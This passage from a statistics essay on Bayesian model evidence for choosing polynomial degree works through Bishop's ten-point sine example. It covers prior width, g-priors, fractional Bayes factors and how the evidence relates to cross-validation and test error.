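| 1 | 4 | 0.98 | 1.91 | 6.64 | 7.62 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.96 | 1.57 | 5.24 | 6.54 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.92 | 1.25 | 12.94 | 14.23 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 12.00 | 12.99 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 11.36 | 11.78 |
| 6 | 0.125 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 10.97 | 10.59 |
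| 7 | 0.063 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 10.72 | 9.38 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 10.63 | 8.34 |
| 9 | 0.016 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 10.78 | 8.53 |

Wilson is right about the downward slope. With halving variances the evidence levels off after degree 6, and the cubic's advantage over degree 9 shrinks from a factor of 300 to about 9. The peak stays at degree 3, however, and would stay there however fast or slowly the variances fell. The squared projections on degrees 4 to 8 are all smaller than the noise variance, and a coefficient with so small a projection lowers the evidence whatever its prior variance. Degree 9 has a larger projection, but if the variances never increase with degree, its gain cannot make up for the losses at degrees 4 to 8. On these data, a falling prior can make the total loss from the extra terms very small, but it cannot turn it into a gain. Wilson also slightly overstates Rasmussen and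 Ghahramani's result, citing it as showing that the evidence favours higher orders, when in their experiment it levelled off.

The third view requires only that a high degree do little harm, not that the evidence rise with degree. The halving prior does well by that standard. For new measurements at the ten inputs, the degree-9 polynomial with this prior has an expected excess risk of 0.052. Plain least squares has 0.090 at degree 9, 0.052 at degree 4 and 0.043 at degree 3. Someone who used all ten coefficients with this prior, without choosing a degree, would therefore do about as well as someone who used least squares and guessed one degree too high.

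### The effective number of parameters

If the prior holds some coefficients close to zero, a plain count of coefficients overstates how much the model can adapt to the data. MacKay, following Gull, replaces the count with

$$\gamma = \sum_{i}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha}$$

The λ's are the eigenvalues of βΦᵀΦ. Each one measures how strongly the data constrain one combination of coefficients, and α measures how strongly the prior pulls that combination towards zero. A combination adds nearly 1 to the sum when its λ is much larger than α, and nearly 0 when its λ is much smaller.

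A straight line w₀ + w₁x through Bishop's ten inputs is small enough to work out. With β = 11.1 the eigenvalues are 141 and 8.9. The larger one belongs to moving the whole line up or down, which all ten points resist. The smaller one belongs to tilting the line about a point near the middle, which changes the heights much less. With α = 10,

$$\gamma = \frac{141}{151}+\frac{8.9}{18.9} = 0.93+0.47 = 1.40$$

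so the line has two coefficients but only 1.4 effective ones. With Bishop's α of 0.005, γ is 2.00 to two decimals, and the prior has almost no influence on the line.

For the orthogonal shapes, the terms of the sum are the shares in the table above. They add up to 6.8 for degree 9 with halving variances, and to 9.2 when every variance is 1. Wilson calls the same sum effective dimensionality and uses it to argue that the number of parameters is a poor guide to a model's complexity.

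### Setting α by the evidence

An analyst who keeps a high degree can use the evidence to choose α. The closed-form expression for the log evidence depends on α, and MacKay showed that at its maximum

$$\alpha\,\mathbf{m}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{m}=\gamma$$

where **m** is the posterior mean. This amounts to estimating the prior variance 1/α as the sum of the squared coefficients divided by the number of coefficients the data have really measured. Both sides change with α, so in practice one guesses α, computes **m** and γ, updates α, and repeats. If the noise level is also unknown, the corresponding estimate of its variance is the sum of squared residuals divided by N − γ.

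For the ten orthogonal shapes with one common variance, α can be found without iteration. The prior variance plus the noise variance has to equal the average squared projection, which is 4.121/10 = 0.412. The prior variance is therefore 0.322, so α is 3.1 and γ is 7.8. The log evidence for degree 9 rises from 8.53 to 10.29. MacKay's approximate error bar on ln α is √(2/γ), here 0.5, so ten points determine α only to within a factor of about 1.7.

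MacKay fitted 60 bump-shaped functions to the 37 points of set X. At α = 6,000 the curve was too flat to follow the data, and at a very small α it oscillated to fit the noise. The most probable value of α was 2.5, with a range of 1.3 to 5.0.

MacKay admits that the procedure at first seemed to him like choosing the prior after seeing the data. He answers that the real prior is the whole collection of priors with different α's, and that a careful Bayesian would average over them. If the evidence has a sharp peak, using only the α at the peak gives nearly the same curve as averaging.

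On Bishop's data, degree 9 has lower evidence than the cubic even after α is tuned. The cubic with variance 1 has a log evidence of 14.23, but comparing against it favours the lower degree, since nobody knew beforehand that degree 3 would be best. Averaging the evidence over all ten degrees avoids this problem and gives a log evidence of 12.28. The averaged evidence is still about four times the evidence for degree 9 with the halving prior and seven times that for degree 9 with the tuned common variance. For this sample, averaging over degrees describes the data better than either degree-9 prior.

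### Letting the degree go to infinity

With suitable variances, nothing prevents the degree from being infinite. Suppose w_k has prior variance v_k, independently of the others. The heights of the curve at two inputs x and x′ then have covariance

$$K(x,x')=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} v_k\,(xx')^k$$

because all the cross terms average to zero. Karvonen, Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *A Probabilistic Taylor Expansion with Applications in Filtering and Differential Equations*, give two cases in which the sum has a simple form:

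- If every v_k is 1, K is 1/(1 − xx′), for inputs strictly between −1 and 1.
- If v_k = λᵏ/k!, K is exp(λxx′), for all inputs.

A function such as K, which gives the covariance between the heights at any two inputs, is a kernel. A prior under which the heights at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian is a Gaussian process. *Fitting very flexible models* (2021) describes the same passage from many weighted features to a kernel for linear regression in general. The coefficients disappear from the calculation. If **K** holds the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs, and **k**(x) those between a new input x and the training inputs, the predicted height is

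$$\mathbf{k}(x)^{\mathsf T}\,(\mathbf{K}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{t}$$

With ten data points this is a system of ten equations, even though the polynomial has infinitely many terms.

Bishop's prior, which gives every coefficient the same variance, also behaves oddly at x = 1. Every power equals 1 there, so the variance of the curve's height is 200 times the number of coefficients. The standard deviation is 28 for a cubic and 45 at degree 9, although the targets never exceed about 1 in size, and it grows without limit as the degree rises. At the other nine inputs the high powers approach zero and the variance levels off. Raising an already very high degree therefore lowers the evidence only through the point at x = 1, and slowly. Going from degree 100 to degree 1,000 would lower the log evidence by a little over one unit.

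The most widely used kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2l²), also contains a polynomial of infinite degree. Expanding the square splits the kernel into two bell-shaped factors and exp(xx′/l²), which *Sharp Asymptotic Theory of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Processes* (2026) writes out as a power series. A curve drawn from this prior is the bell curve exp(−x²/2l²) times an infinite polynomial whose degree-k coefficient has variance 1/(l²ᵏk!). These variances can rise with degree before the factorial brings them down. With l = 0.3, the standard deviation of the coefficients rises from 1 at degree 0 to 89 at degree 11, then falls.

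*Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit* (2022) proves that as the kernel becomes very wide, Gaussian process regression turns into polynomial or spline regression, depending on the kernel.

Oates and Sullivan (2019), in *A Modern Retrospective on Probabilistic Numerics*, trace this idea to Henri Poincaré. In 1896 he put independent normal distributions on the coefficients of an infinite power series and asked for the probable value of the function at a new point, given its values at n others. He set no condition on the variances, so the series might not converge.

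### The scaling of the prior

With a large model, the analyst chooses how quickly the prior variances of the coefficients shrink instead of choosing the degree. Rasmussen and Ghahramani call their own example unsatisfactory because it isn't obvious how to choose the exponent that sets this rate. One approach they suggest is to consider how much the curve should change between nearby inputs. The expected squared change shrinks as the square of the distance for smooth functions, but only in proportion to the distance for Brownian paths. An analyst may have an opinion about this without having one about the thousandth coefficient. Rasmussen and Ghahramani also point out that tuning a continuous number may be easier than searching over model sizes, although the scaling of the prior is hard to analyse for some models.

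A poor choice of basis functions can lead to poor predictions. The University of Edinburgh notes give an example with a million evenly spaced bumps on the interval from 0 to 1, each about a millionth wide, and 20 observations. Almost every coefficient keeps its prior distribution, so the predictions match the prior's except right next to a data point. This happens because the bumps are so narrow, not because there are so many.

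The notes warn that tuning a few settings by marginal likelihood can still overfit, though it is less prone to this than tuning all the coefficients. This happens with Bishop's ten points if each of the ten shapes gets its own prior variance, chosen to maximise the evidence. The best variance for a shape is its squared projection minus 0.09, or zero if that is negative. Only the shapes of degrees 0, 1, 3 and 9 get nonzero variances, and the log evidence is 16.2, higher than for any single degree. But the variances for degrees 0 and 9 are nonzero only because of noise, and the posterior mean keeps 68% of the degree-9 projection, compared with 15% under the halving prior.

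The analyst therefore has to supply a rule that ties the variances together with one or two adjustable numbers, such as an exponent and an overall scale. Karvonen and colleagues likewise fix the pattern of variances for their power series in advance, because maximum likelihood either cannot select the separate constants or selects ones that make no difference to the posterior. Gelman described this as his own obstacle in the exchange with MacKay. He wrote that the crudeness of his models, rather than computing, usually keeps him from fitting a bigger one. Bigger models need bigger prior distributions, he wrote, and until recently he had not thought very seriously about how to build them.

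## How much the chosen degree depends on the prior

The marginal likelihood, or evidence, depends on the prior, and researchers disagree about whether that is a fault. Llorente and colleagues note that wider priors generally lower the evidence, so different priors can select different models, and that some statisticians therefore reject the evidence as a basis for comparing models. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, don't count this sensitivity as a drawback, because the evidence is by definition the probability of generating the data from the prior. The practical question when choosing a degree is how much the prior must change to change the selected degree.

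### Six prior widths on the ten points

The orthogonal-shape calculation gave each coefficient a prior standard deviation s of 1. The table shows the results for other values of s, with the noise still at 0.3. The entries are log evidence relative to the model with no coefficients, except in the last column, which shows the fraction of each projection that remains in the fitted curve.

| s | M = 0 | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 | M = 4 | M = 8 | highest | share kept |
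|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.88 | 1.83 | 1.66 | 3 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 4.82 | 4.56 | 9.09 | 8.74 | 7.54 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 7.62 | 6.54 | 14.23 | 12.99 | 8.34 | 3 | 0.917 |
| 10 | −1.58 | 4.00 | 0.67 | 6.90 | 3.40 | −10.26 | 3 | 0.999 |
| 100 | −3.88 | −0.60 | −6.22 | −2.29 | −8.09 | −30.96 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 10,000 | −8.49 | −9.81 | −20.04 | −20.71 | −31.12 | −72.41 | 0 | 1.000 |

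Degree 3 has the highest evidence at every prior width below about 43. The straight line has the highest evidence between 43 and about 2,700, and the flat line does beyond that. At a width of 43, each shape typically adds a curve with an RMS height of about 14, while the data never go much beyond 1. Nobody who had seen the units of the measurements would propose a prior that wide, so the choice of degree 3 is fairly safe in this basis.

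The strength of the preference for degree 3 is much less robust to the prior. The Bayes factor for degree 3 over degree 4 is 1.05 at s = 0.1, 1.4 at s = 0.3, 3.5 at s = 1 and 33 at s = 10. At s = 0.1 the evidence is almost flat from degree 3 onwards, with degree 8 only 0.23 behind, because adding a coefficient that the prior keeps near zero barely lowers it.

### The Lindley–Bartlett effect

For s much larger than the noise standard deviation σ, the change in log evidence from adding one shape is approximately

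$$\Delta_k \approx \frac{c_k^2}{2\sigma^2}-\ln\frac{s}{\sigma}$$

The first term is the gain in fit, and it stops growing once the prior is wide enough that it barely constrains the coefficient. The second term is a penalty that grows without limit, by 2.3 units per coefficient for every tenfold widening of the prior. With a wide enough prior, the simpler model therefore has the higher marginal likelihood whatever the data are.

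The cubic projection in the ten points is 4.4 noise standard deviations from zero, a distance that noise alone would produce about once in 100,000 samples. A significance test would therefore keep the cubic term, yet at s = 10,000 the evidence is about 54,000 times higher for the straight line than for the cubic. Dennis Lindley described this kind of conflict in 1957, and Maurice Bartlett pointed out later that year that it depends on the width of the prior.

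Raising s barely changes the fitted curves. At s = 10 the posterior mean of the cubic keeps 99.9% of each projection, and raising s to 10,000 moves the curve by less than 0.001 at any of the ten inputs. Over the same range, however, the Bayes factor between the cubic and the straight line goes from 18 in favour of the cubic to 54,000 in favour of the line. Lotfi and colleagues explain that, in general, a diffuse prior can have a low marginal likelihood because it gives most of its probability to other data sets, yet still lead to a good posterior once a few observations have narrowed it down.

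This is where the two sides disagree. If the prior is a serious statement about which curves are likely, then a cubic model with s = 10,000 made an absurd prediction, and its low evidence is correct. If the analyst chose a huge width only to avoid influencing the fit, then the low evidence penalises a choice that was not meant to express a belief about the curves. Choosing a wide prior for that reason is common and harmless when the degree is fixed, but the same prior can be terrible for comparing degrees.

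### Why a flat prior leaves the evidence undefined

The limit of this practice is a flat prior, which has the same density at every value of a coefficient. Statisticians call it improper because its integral is infinite, so no constant can make it integrate to one. Its density can be any positive constant c.

The arbitrary constant c in an improper prior does not affect the posterior for a single degree, because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' theorem and cancels. The evidence, however, equals c times an ordinary integral, so it does depend on c. Llorente and colleagues show that a Bayes factor between two models with improper priors contains the ratio of their two constants, which the analyst can set to anything. A cubic has two more coefficients than a straight line, so multiplying the constant for each coefficient by ten multiplies the Bayes factor for the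 cubic over the line by a hundred.

The arbitrary constant in an improper prior cancels when both models share the parameter. An analyst could therefore put a flat prior on the intercept, which polynomials of every degree include, and still compare degrees, as long as the coefficients that distinguish them have proper priors.

Replacing the flat prior with a very wide Gaussian does not solve the problem, because the evidence for every degree tends to zero as the width goes to infinity.

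### Powers of x, and a mismatch with Bishop's plot

The orthogonal polynomials made the calculation easy, but Bishop gave independent priors to the coefficients of the plain powers of x. The two versions give different answers even though they contain the same curves of each degree.

The next table uses the closed-form log evidence for the ten printed targets, with powers of x as basis functions and β = 11.1. The middle row uses Bishop's α of 0.005.

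| α | prior s.d. of each coefficient | M = 0 | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 | M = 4 | highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −20.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 | −14.1 | −13.5 | 7 or above |
| 0.005 | 14 | −23.1 | −17.9 | −20.3 | −13.9 | −13.7 | 4 |
| 0.0002 | 71 | −24.7 | −21.1 | −25.1 | −18.4 | −20.0 | 3 |

With Bishop's α, the evidence for degree 4 is 1.25 times that for degree 3. The log evidence then falls slowly, to −14.4 at degree 5 and −15.9 at degree 8. If degrees 0 to 8 were equally probable beforehand, the posterior probabilities would be 0.34 for degree 4, 0.28 for degree 3 and 0.18 for degree 5. This near-tie does not reproduce the clear preference for degree 3 that Bishop reports.

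The recalculated values don't match the printed plot either. Its vertical axis runs from −26 to −18, and the values for degree 3 and above are all well above −18. Bishop does not state the noise precision, but any plausible value that keeps degree 0 within the printed range still puts degree 3 near −14. The errata by Svensén and Bishop change "model evidence" to "model log evidence" in the caption but do not change the plotted values.

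A wider prior, with α = 0.0002, would bring degrees 0 to 4 within the range of the printed axis and restore the peak at degree 3. This may be a coincidence, and nothing in the errata suggests that Bishop used this value. To repeat the calculation, readers can start from *Model evidence*, a Python example that computes the log evidence for sinusoidal data with one basis function per power of x.

At α = 0.005, the evidence still rises at degree 1, dips at degree 2 and jumps at degree 3, but it is no longer higher at degree 3 than at degree 4. This change comes from the prior on the coefficients of the powers. The least-squares cubic needs coefficients of −25 and 17, which incur a large penalty when the prior standard deviation is 14. Adding x⁴ lets the polynomial make nearly the same curve with smaller coefficients. As a result, F, the sum of the misfit and the penalty on the coefficients,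 falls by 1.16, although the least-squares misfit alone would fall by only 0.003. The complexity term reduces the gain by 0.93, so the log evidence rises by about 0.22.

At α = 1 this effect dominates. A cubic with coefficients of about 1 can barely bend, and each higher power adds a little more bend for a small complexity penalty, so the log evidence rises from −14.1 at degree 3 to −11.4 at degree 7, where it is still increasing.

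### MacKay's Hermite functions

Changing the basis can also change the set of curves a model can represent, and then the effect is larger. MacKay generated his smooth data set Y from the Hermite function 1.1(1 − x + 2x²)exp(−x²/2). On these data, the three-coefficient Hermite model has a log evidence of 42.2, and the next best model, built from bell-shaped bumps, has 27.1. The data are therefore more than three million times as probable under the Hermite model.

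On set X, the same family came last. Its best version used 18 coefficients and reached −66, well below even the polynomials' −47.

MacKay knew which function had produced the data, so an analyst without that knowledge could not have arranged the win on set Y. The win still shows how much a correct guess about the form of the curve can help, and the loss on set X shows how much the results suffer when the same guess is wrong. MacKay accepts both outcomes. In his view, the analyst should try many priors and basis sets, treat each as a separate hypothesis about the world, and rank them by their evidence.

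### Setting α by maximising the evidence

The most common remedy is to use the α with the highest evidence at each degree, as MacKay did for his polynomials, instead of fixing the prior's width by hand. To compare models, he then multiplies the evidence by the width of its peak in ln α and by the prior density there. That density cancels in a comparison because every model includes an α with the same prior. Where such a prior does matter, MacKay estimates that the subjectivity of the choice changes the log evidence by about ±1 for a scale that is uncertain by a few orders of magnitude.

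For the orthogonal shapes, the rule that gave a prior variance of 0.322 at degree 9 sets s to 0.92 at degree 3, where the log evidence is 14.25. Degree 4 reaches 13.14 with its own best width, so the evidence for degree 3 is about 3 times higher, and no width has to be chosen in advance. The Lindley–Bartlett effect disappears because fitting the width to the data rules out absurdly wide priors.

The basis still matters. In powers of x, the cubic's best log evidence over all α is about −13.9, while degree 7 reaches −11.4 with α fixed at 1. Tuning α for each degree in that basis would therefore select degree 7 or higher.

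Tuning can also go wrong at a fixed degree. Lotfi and colleagues note that the evidence can prefer a prior so narrow that it excludes the best coefficients, because a prior wide enough to include them also includes many curves that fit badly. The cubic in powers of x nearly has this problem. Its evidence has two peaks as α varies, −13.9 near α = 0.007 and −14.1 near α = 1, with a shallow dip between them. At the second peak the fitted cubic has a training error of 0.45, compared with 0.46 for the least-squares straight line and 0.19 for the least-squares cubic. A cubic that misses the wave therefore has almost the same evidence as one that follows it, and a search that starts from a large α may stop at the second peak.

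The opposite failure, overfitting, requires more adjustable settings. Lotfi and colleagues gave a Gaussian process a small neural network as its prior mean and trained the network by maximising the evidence. The model fitted the training points but made confident, poor predictions elsewhere. The prior mean does not enter the Occam factor, so the evidence did not penalise the network for adapting to the data.

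### Priors that do not depend on the basis

Minka (1998), in *Bayesian linear regression*, objects to an independent prior on each coefficient because rescaling a measurement can change the conclusions, even qualitatively. If x ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the coefficient of x³ for the same curve would be a thousand times smaller, so the same α would give a quite different prior over curves.

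The alternative is to scale the prior by the inputs themselves. The coefficients get a Gaussian prior with mean zero and covariance

$$g\,\sigma^2\,(\Phi^{\mathsf T}\Phi)^{-1}$$

Statisticians call this the g-prior, after the econometrician Arnold Zellner. Minka's α is 1/g. Relative to the model with no coefficients, the log evidence becomes

$$\frac{g}{1+g}\sum_{k=0}^{M}\frac{c_k^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{M+1}{2}\ln(1+g)$$

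The sum depends only on which curves are available at degree M, so powers of x, Legendre polynomials and Hermite polynomials all give the same value. The orthogonal-shape example uses the same formula, with g = s²/σ². The first table is therefore also a sensitivity table for the g-prior in any polynomial basis, with s = 1 corresponding to g = 11.1.

Minka tested the method on 50 artificial points with a known noise variance of 10, generated from a polynomial of order 3. For each order from 1 to 6, the program set g to its best value. The likelihood rose with each order, while the evidence peaked clearly at order 3. The test favored the method because the true curve was one of the candidates. On Bishop's ten points, the same rule gives the tuned values above, with degree 3 ahead of degree 4 by 1.1.

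The g-prior depends on where the measurements lie, so moving an input changes the analyst's supposed prior beliefs about the curve. It also shrinks every shape by the same factor, g/(1+g), so it cannot favor smooth curves as priors scaled by frequency do. The analyst must still choose a width. For the ten points, the straight line is chosen again when g exceeds about 20,000.

### Fractional and intrinsic Bayes factors

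Other remedies keep the improper prior and use part of the data to make it proper. Llorente and colleagues describe the main versions.

A partial Bayes factor updates the flat prior on a few training points and uses the resulting posterior as the prior for the remaining points. It equals the Bayes factor for all the data divided by the Bayes factor for the training points, so the arbitrary constants cancel. The result depends on which training points are chosen, so the intrinsic Bayes factor averages over all the smallest usable training sets, using either an arithmetic or a geometric mean.

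With a flat prior, a polynomial of degree M needs M+1 training points. Comparing a cubic with a quartic on ten points therefore uses five of them for training, and there are 252 ways to choose those five. Including degree 9 in the comparison would use all ten points for training and leave none for scoring.

The fractional Bayes factor avoids choosing points by raising the whole likelihood to a power b between 0 and 1:

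$$\text{FBF}=\frac{Z_1}{Z_2}\bigg/\frac{Z_1(b)}{Z_2(b)},\qquad Z_i(b)=\int p(\mathbf{t}\mid\mathbf{w},M_i)^{\,b}\,h_i(\mathbf{w})\,d\mathbf{w}$$

Here h is the unnormalised flat prior and Z is Z(1). For polynomials with known noise, the integrals are simple and the log score of degree M relative to the model with no coefficients is

$$(1-b)\sum_{k=0}^{M}\frac{c_k^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{M+1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{b}$$

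This is the g-prior formula again, with b = 1/(1+g), so choosing b still means choosing the prior width. Setting b = 5/10, because a quartic needs five training points, gives the same scores as s = 0.3 in the first table, where degree 3 beats degree 4 by a factor of only 1.4.

The data have to be divided in some way like this. Llorente and colleagues also describe using the normalised likelihood of all the data as the prior for the same data. On the ten points, the penalty is then only 0.35 per coefficient and the gain in fit is unchanged, so degree 9, which passes through every target, comes within 0.14 of degree 3.

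### Reporting the choice across several priors

None of these remedies gives a single correct prior width. An analyst could settle the dispute in a particular case by stating which priors they consider defensible and showing how the chosen degree changes across them.

For the ten points, widths from s = 0.3 to s = 10 in the basis-free version cover typical contributions from about 0.1 to 3 in height, a wide range for targets of about 1. Degree 3 has the highest marginal likelihood at every width in this range. Its Bayes factor over the straight line is always at least 18, while its Bayes factor over degree 4 ranges from 1.4 to 33. A straight line is therefore too simple, but the strength of the evidence against a quartic depends on the prior.

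Independent priors on powers of x need more care, because the chosen degree ranges from 3 to 7 or above, depending on α. Drawing curves from the prior helps decide which values of α to keep. At α = 1 the curves' heights look reasonable, but cubics drawn from that prior are almost straight lines. The power series of the sine wave starts with 6.3x − 41x³ + 82x⁵, so anyone who thinks the data might complete a full wave should rule out a prior standard deviation of 1 on those coefficients before computing any evidence.

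## Whether the model with the highest evidence predicts best

After choosing a prior, an analyst can rank the degrees by evidence, but may only want to predict new measurements well. The evidence does measure prediction in a sense, because the log evidence is a sum of scores for predicting each data point from the ones before it. Researchers disagree about whether these are the right predictions to score.

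### Scoring the points one at a time

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Applying this rule repeatedly to the targets gives

$$\ln p(\mathbf{t}\mid M)=\ln p(t_1\mid M)+\ln p(t_2\mid t_1,M)+\dots+\ln p(t_N\mid t_1,\dots,t_{N-1},M)$$

Each term is a log score, the logarithm of the density that the model assigns to a target before conditioning on it. The first prediction averages over the prior on the coefficients, and each later one averages over their posterior given the earlier targets.

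For example, a flat-line model with a prior variance of 0.1 on the height of the line and noise of standard deviation 0.3 predicts 0 ± 0.44 for the first target. The first of Bishop's targets is 0.349, so this prediction scores −0.41. The model then predicts 0.18 ± 0.37 for the second target, which is 0.831, and scores −1.45. It predicts 0.41 ± 0.35 for the third, which is 1.007, and scores −1.35. The total, −3.21, is the log evidence for these three points. Taking them in reverse order gives scores of −2.76, −0.26 and −0.20, which also add up to −3.21 before rounding.

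Predictions that the model made when it knew almost nothing therefore count as much as those it made at the end.

### Cross-validation at every hold-out size

Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, build on the fact that the order does not matter. If we average the sum over every possible order, the term for the last point becomes the average score for predicting each point from all the others, which is leave-one-out cross-validation. The term before it becomes the average score when two points are left out, and so on back to the prior. Writing S(p) for the average log score of an omitted point over all the ways of leaving out p points, the identity is

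$$\ln p(\mathbf{t}\mid M)=\sum_{p=1}^{N}S(p)$$

For the flat line and the same three targets:

| points left out | points to learn from | scores averaged | S(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −0.41, −1.91, −2.76 | −1.69 |
| 2 | 1 | six scores, from −2.39 to 0.05 | −0.87 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.20, −0.41, −1.35 | −0.65 |
| total | | | −3.21 |

With ten points there are 1,023 possible held-out sets, and the closed-form evidence covers all of them in one calculation.

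Porta Mana (2019), in *A relation between log-likelihood and cross-validation log-scores*, derives the same identity and takes it as a reason to prefer the evidence to any single cross-validation score, because the evidence tests a model on data sets of every size. Fong and Holmes take it as a reason for caution. In *Cross-validation vs. marginal likelihoods*, a thread on the forum for the statistical software Stan, one commenter calls the idea old and says that averaging over training sizes suits someone who will use the model on new data sets of unknown size, while leave-one-out suits someone who will predict from about as many points as they already have. Most people fitting a curve are in the second position, so the early scores are hard to justify as a guide to their future errors.

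It makes little difference on Bishop's ten points. The table gives average log scores per point for the orthogonal shapes with prior standard deviation s = 1. The middle column is the log evidence divided by ten.

| degree | no points to learn from | average over all sizes | nine points to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.07 | −1.24 | −1.31 |
| 3 | −1.03 | −0.58 | −0.27 |
| 4 | −1.05 | −0.71 | −0.41 |
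| 8 | −1.11 | −1.17 | −1.36 |
| 9 | −1.15 | −1.15 | −1.15 |

The cubic scores best in every column. The straight line scores worse with nine points than with none, because the data narrow its predictions around the wrong shape. The degree-9 score never changes, because the ten targets are independent under this prior and nine of them carry no information about the tenth.

With a much wider prior, the evidence and the predictive score rank the models differently. At s = 100, the evidence is about five times higher for the straight line than for the cubic, yet with nine points to learn from, the cubic scores −0.30 per point and the line −1.36. Factoring the evidence by the chain rule shows that the cubic's disadvantage comes from its third and fourth predictions. Two points determine a line, so from the third point on, the line's prediction errors are on the scale of the noise. A cubic needs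 four points, so its third and fourth predictions still have errors on the scale of the prior, and the wider the prior, the lower the density it gives those two targets. Predictions after the fourth point depend little on s.

Fong and Holmes show the same effect on 100 points from a straight line with noise variance 1. They compared a constant, a line and a parabola, with three prior variances on the slope and curvature. With a variance of 0.1 or 1, the line had the highest evidence. With a variance of 10,000, the constant did, with a log evidence of −158.8 against −160.8 for the line and −166.9 for the parabola. Fong and Holmes propose fitting each model to part of the data, say 10% or 50%, in a preparatory phase and scoring only its later predictions. After preparation on ten points, the line scored highest even under the widest prior. The scores, rescaled to 100 points, were −153.8 for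 the constant, −150.9 for the line and −152.3 for the parabola.

Using more preparatory points makes the score less able to reject an unnecessary coefficient, because such a coefficient does the most damage to the early predictions, which the score then leaves out. The line's lead over the parabola was 1.39 after ten preparatory points, 0.40 after 50 and 0.18 after 90. Leave-one-out cross-validation leaves out nearly all the early predictions, which is why it tends to choose models that are slightly too large.

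### Where the evidence and the test error agree

In one example, Bishop fits the sine data with nine bump-shaped functions and a constant, sets the noise to its true level, and varies α, the precision of the prior. On his plot, the evidence peaks close to the α with the lowest test error.

The ten orthogonal shapes help to explain this. For degree 9 with one common prior variance, the evidence was highest at α = 3.1. The α that minimises the expected error for new measurements at the same inputs, calculated from the true sine curve, is 2.2. The excess risk is 0.076 at the first value and 0.075 at the second, so choosing α by evidence raises it only slightly. The two choices agree because maximising the evidence sets the prior variance plus the noise variance equal to the average squared projection. Over repeated samples that average is 0.45 + 0.09, and the prior variance that minimises the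 risk is also 0.45. This explanation holds only if the model includes all ten shapes and the noise level is right.

MacKay compared the evidence with the test error for splines on his data set X, using 37 points for fitting and 90 for testing. He varied the exponent p, which sets how strongly the prior penalizes sharp bends. The two measures followed the same overall trends and gave similar rankings of the splines. When he tuned α, the evidence peaked among the minima of the test error.

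Some theory also links evidence to prediction. A PAC-Bayes bound is a figure that a model's expected error on new data stays below, with high probability over the training sample. Lotfi and colleagues describe a result by Germain and others in which, for likelihoods that stay within fixed limits, the bound falls as the evidence rises. The bound applies to a single curve drawn at random from the posterior, whereas people usually predict with the average of all the curves. It also requires the analyst to fix the model before seeing the data. Comparing k models adds a penalty of ln k, which is only 2.3 for ten polynomial degrees, but tuning a continuous setting amounts to comparing infinitely many models, so the guarantee is lost.

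### MacKay's five reasons for disagreement

MacKay did not conclude from his splines that the evidence always predicts test error. He gave five reasons why the two can part:

1. Test error is noisy. In his tuning of α, each test set was more than twice the size of the training set, and the best values of α from two test sets still differed by more than the error bar that the evidence gave.
2. The evidence yields probabilities, and the most probable model will sometimes not be the best one. The cubic's 0.71 on Bishop's points leaves plenty of room for that.
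3. The evidence depends on more than the fitted curve. Two models can arrive at the same curve, and so have the same test error, while the one that was more flexible beforehand has the lower evidence. The cubics with s = 10 and s = 10,000 are such a pair, with almost the same curve and a gap of 27.6 in log evidence.
4. People usually measure the test error of the single most probable curve, while the evidence reflects the whole posterior. MacKay expected a closer match if one averaged the test error over curves from the posterior, which is harder to compute.
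5. All of the models may be poor, for instance because the prior does not suit the problem.

The fifth interested him most. He argued that if the evidence and the test error disagree, the analyst has learned that some assumption is wrong and should look for a better model. Switching to test error would discard that information. His example came from restoring blurred images. For years nobody working on one popular method set α by the evidence. When Gull did, the results were disappointing, which exposed a poor prior that researchers then replaced with much better ones.

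This is good advice for someone with time to improve the model, but it is less useful to someone who has to choose a degree today. Bishop otherwise recommends comparing models on the training data alone, but for that situation he advises keeping an independent test set to check the final system, because the evidence can mislead when the assumptions are invalid.

### The prior and the trained model

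Lotfi and colleagues go further than MacKay, arguing that the evidence and the test error can disagree even when nothing has gone wrong, because they measure different things. The evidence is the probability that the prior would generate the training data, but an analyst choosing a model for prediction needs the probability that the posterior would generate new data. A model with a vague prior can therefore have low evidence and still predict new data well.

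Their simplest example estimates the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1. Beyond a certain width, widening the prior on the mean no longer changes the predictions but keeps lowering the evidence. They then construct a model with a narrow prior in the wrong place, centred on 2 with variance 0.07. It fits the data poorly, yet it has higher evidence than a model with a wide prior that fits well.

Their next example is close to polynomial regression. They generated 100 noisy points between 0 and 1 from a Fourier series of order 9, then compared a model of order 9, which contains the true function, with one of order 3, which doesn't. Every coefficient had a prior standard deviation of 1. The order-3 model predicted worse, because it fitted the true function much less closely, but its evidence was about 65 billion times higher (its log evidence was 53.8, against 28.9 for order 9).

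Lotfi and colleagues found the reason by plotting each model's average score for the next point against the number of points already seen. The order-3 model scored higher until about 50 points, and the order-9 model scored higher after that. The evidence also includes the early scores, on which order 9 did worse, so it stayed higher for order 3 until there were 297 points. Between about 50 and 297 points, the model with the higher evidence predicted worse.

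The true coefficients had a standard deviation of one over the frequency squared. At frequency 9 that is 1/81, so the prior was 81 times too wide. Lotfi and colleagues also tried an order-9 model with the correct shrinking prior, and it predicted well at every data size. After 50 points its fit was nearly identical to that of the first order-9 model, yet its evidence was higher. MacKay would presumably call this an instance of his fifth reason, and the remedy is the one he recommended. But someone who had only the two original models would have chosen the wrong one, and could not have detected the mistake from the evidence alone.

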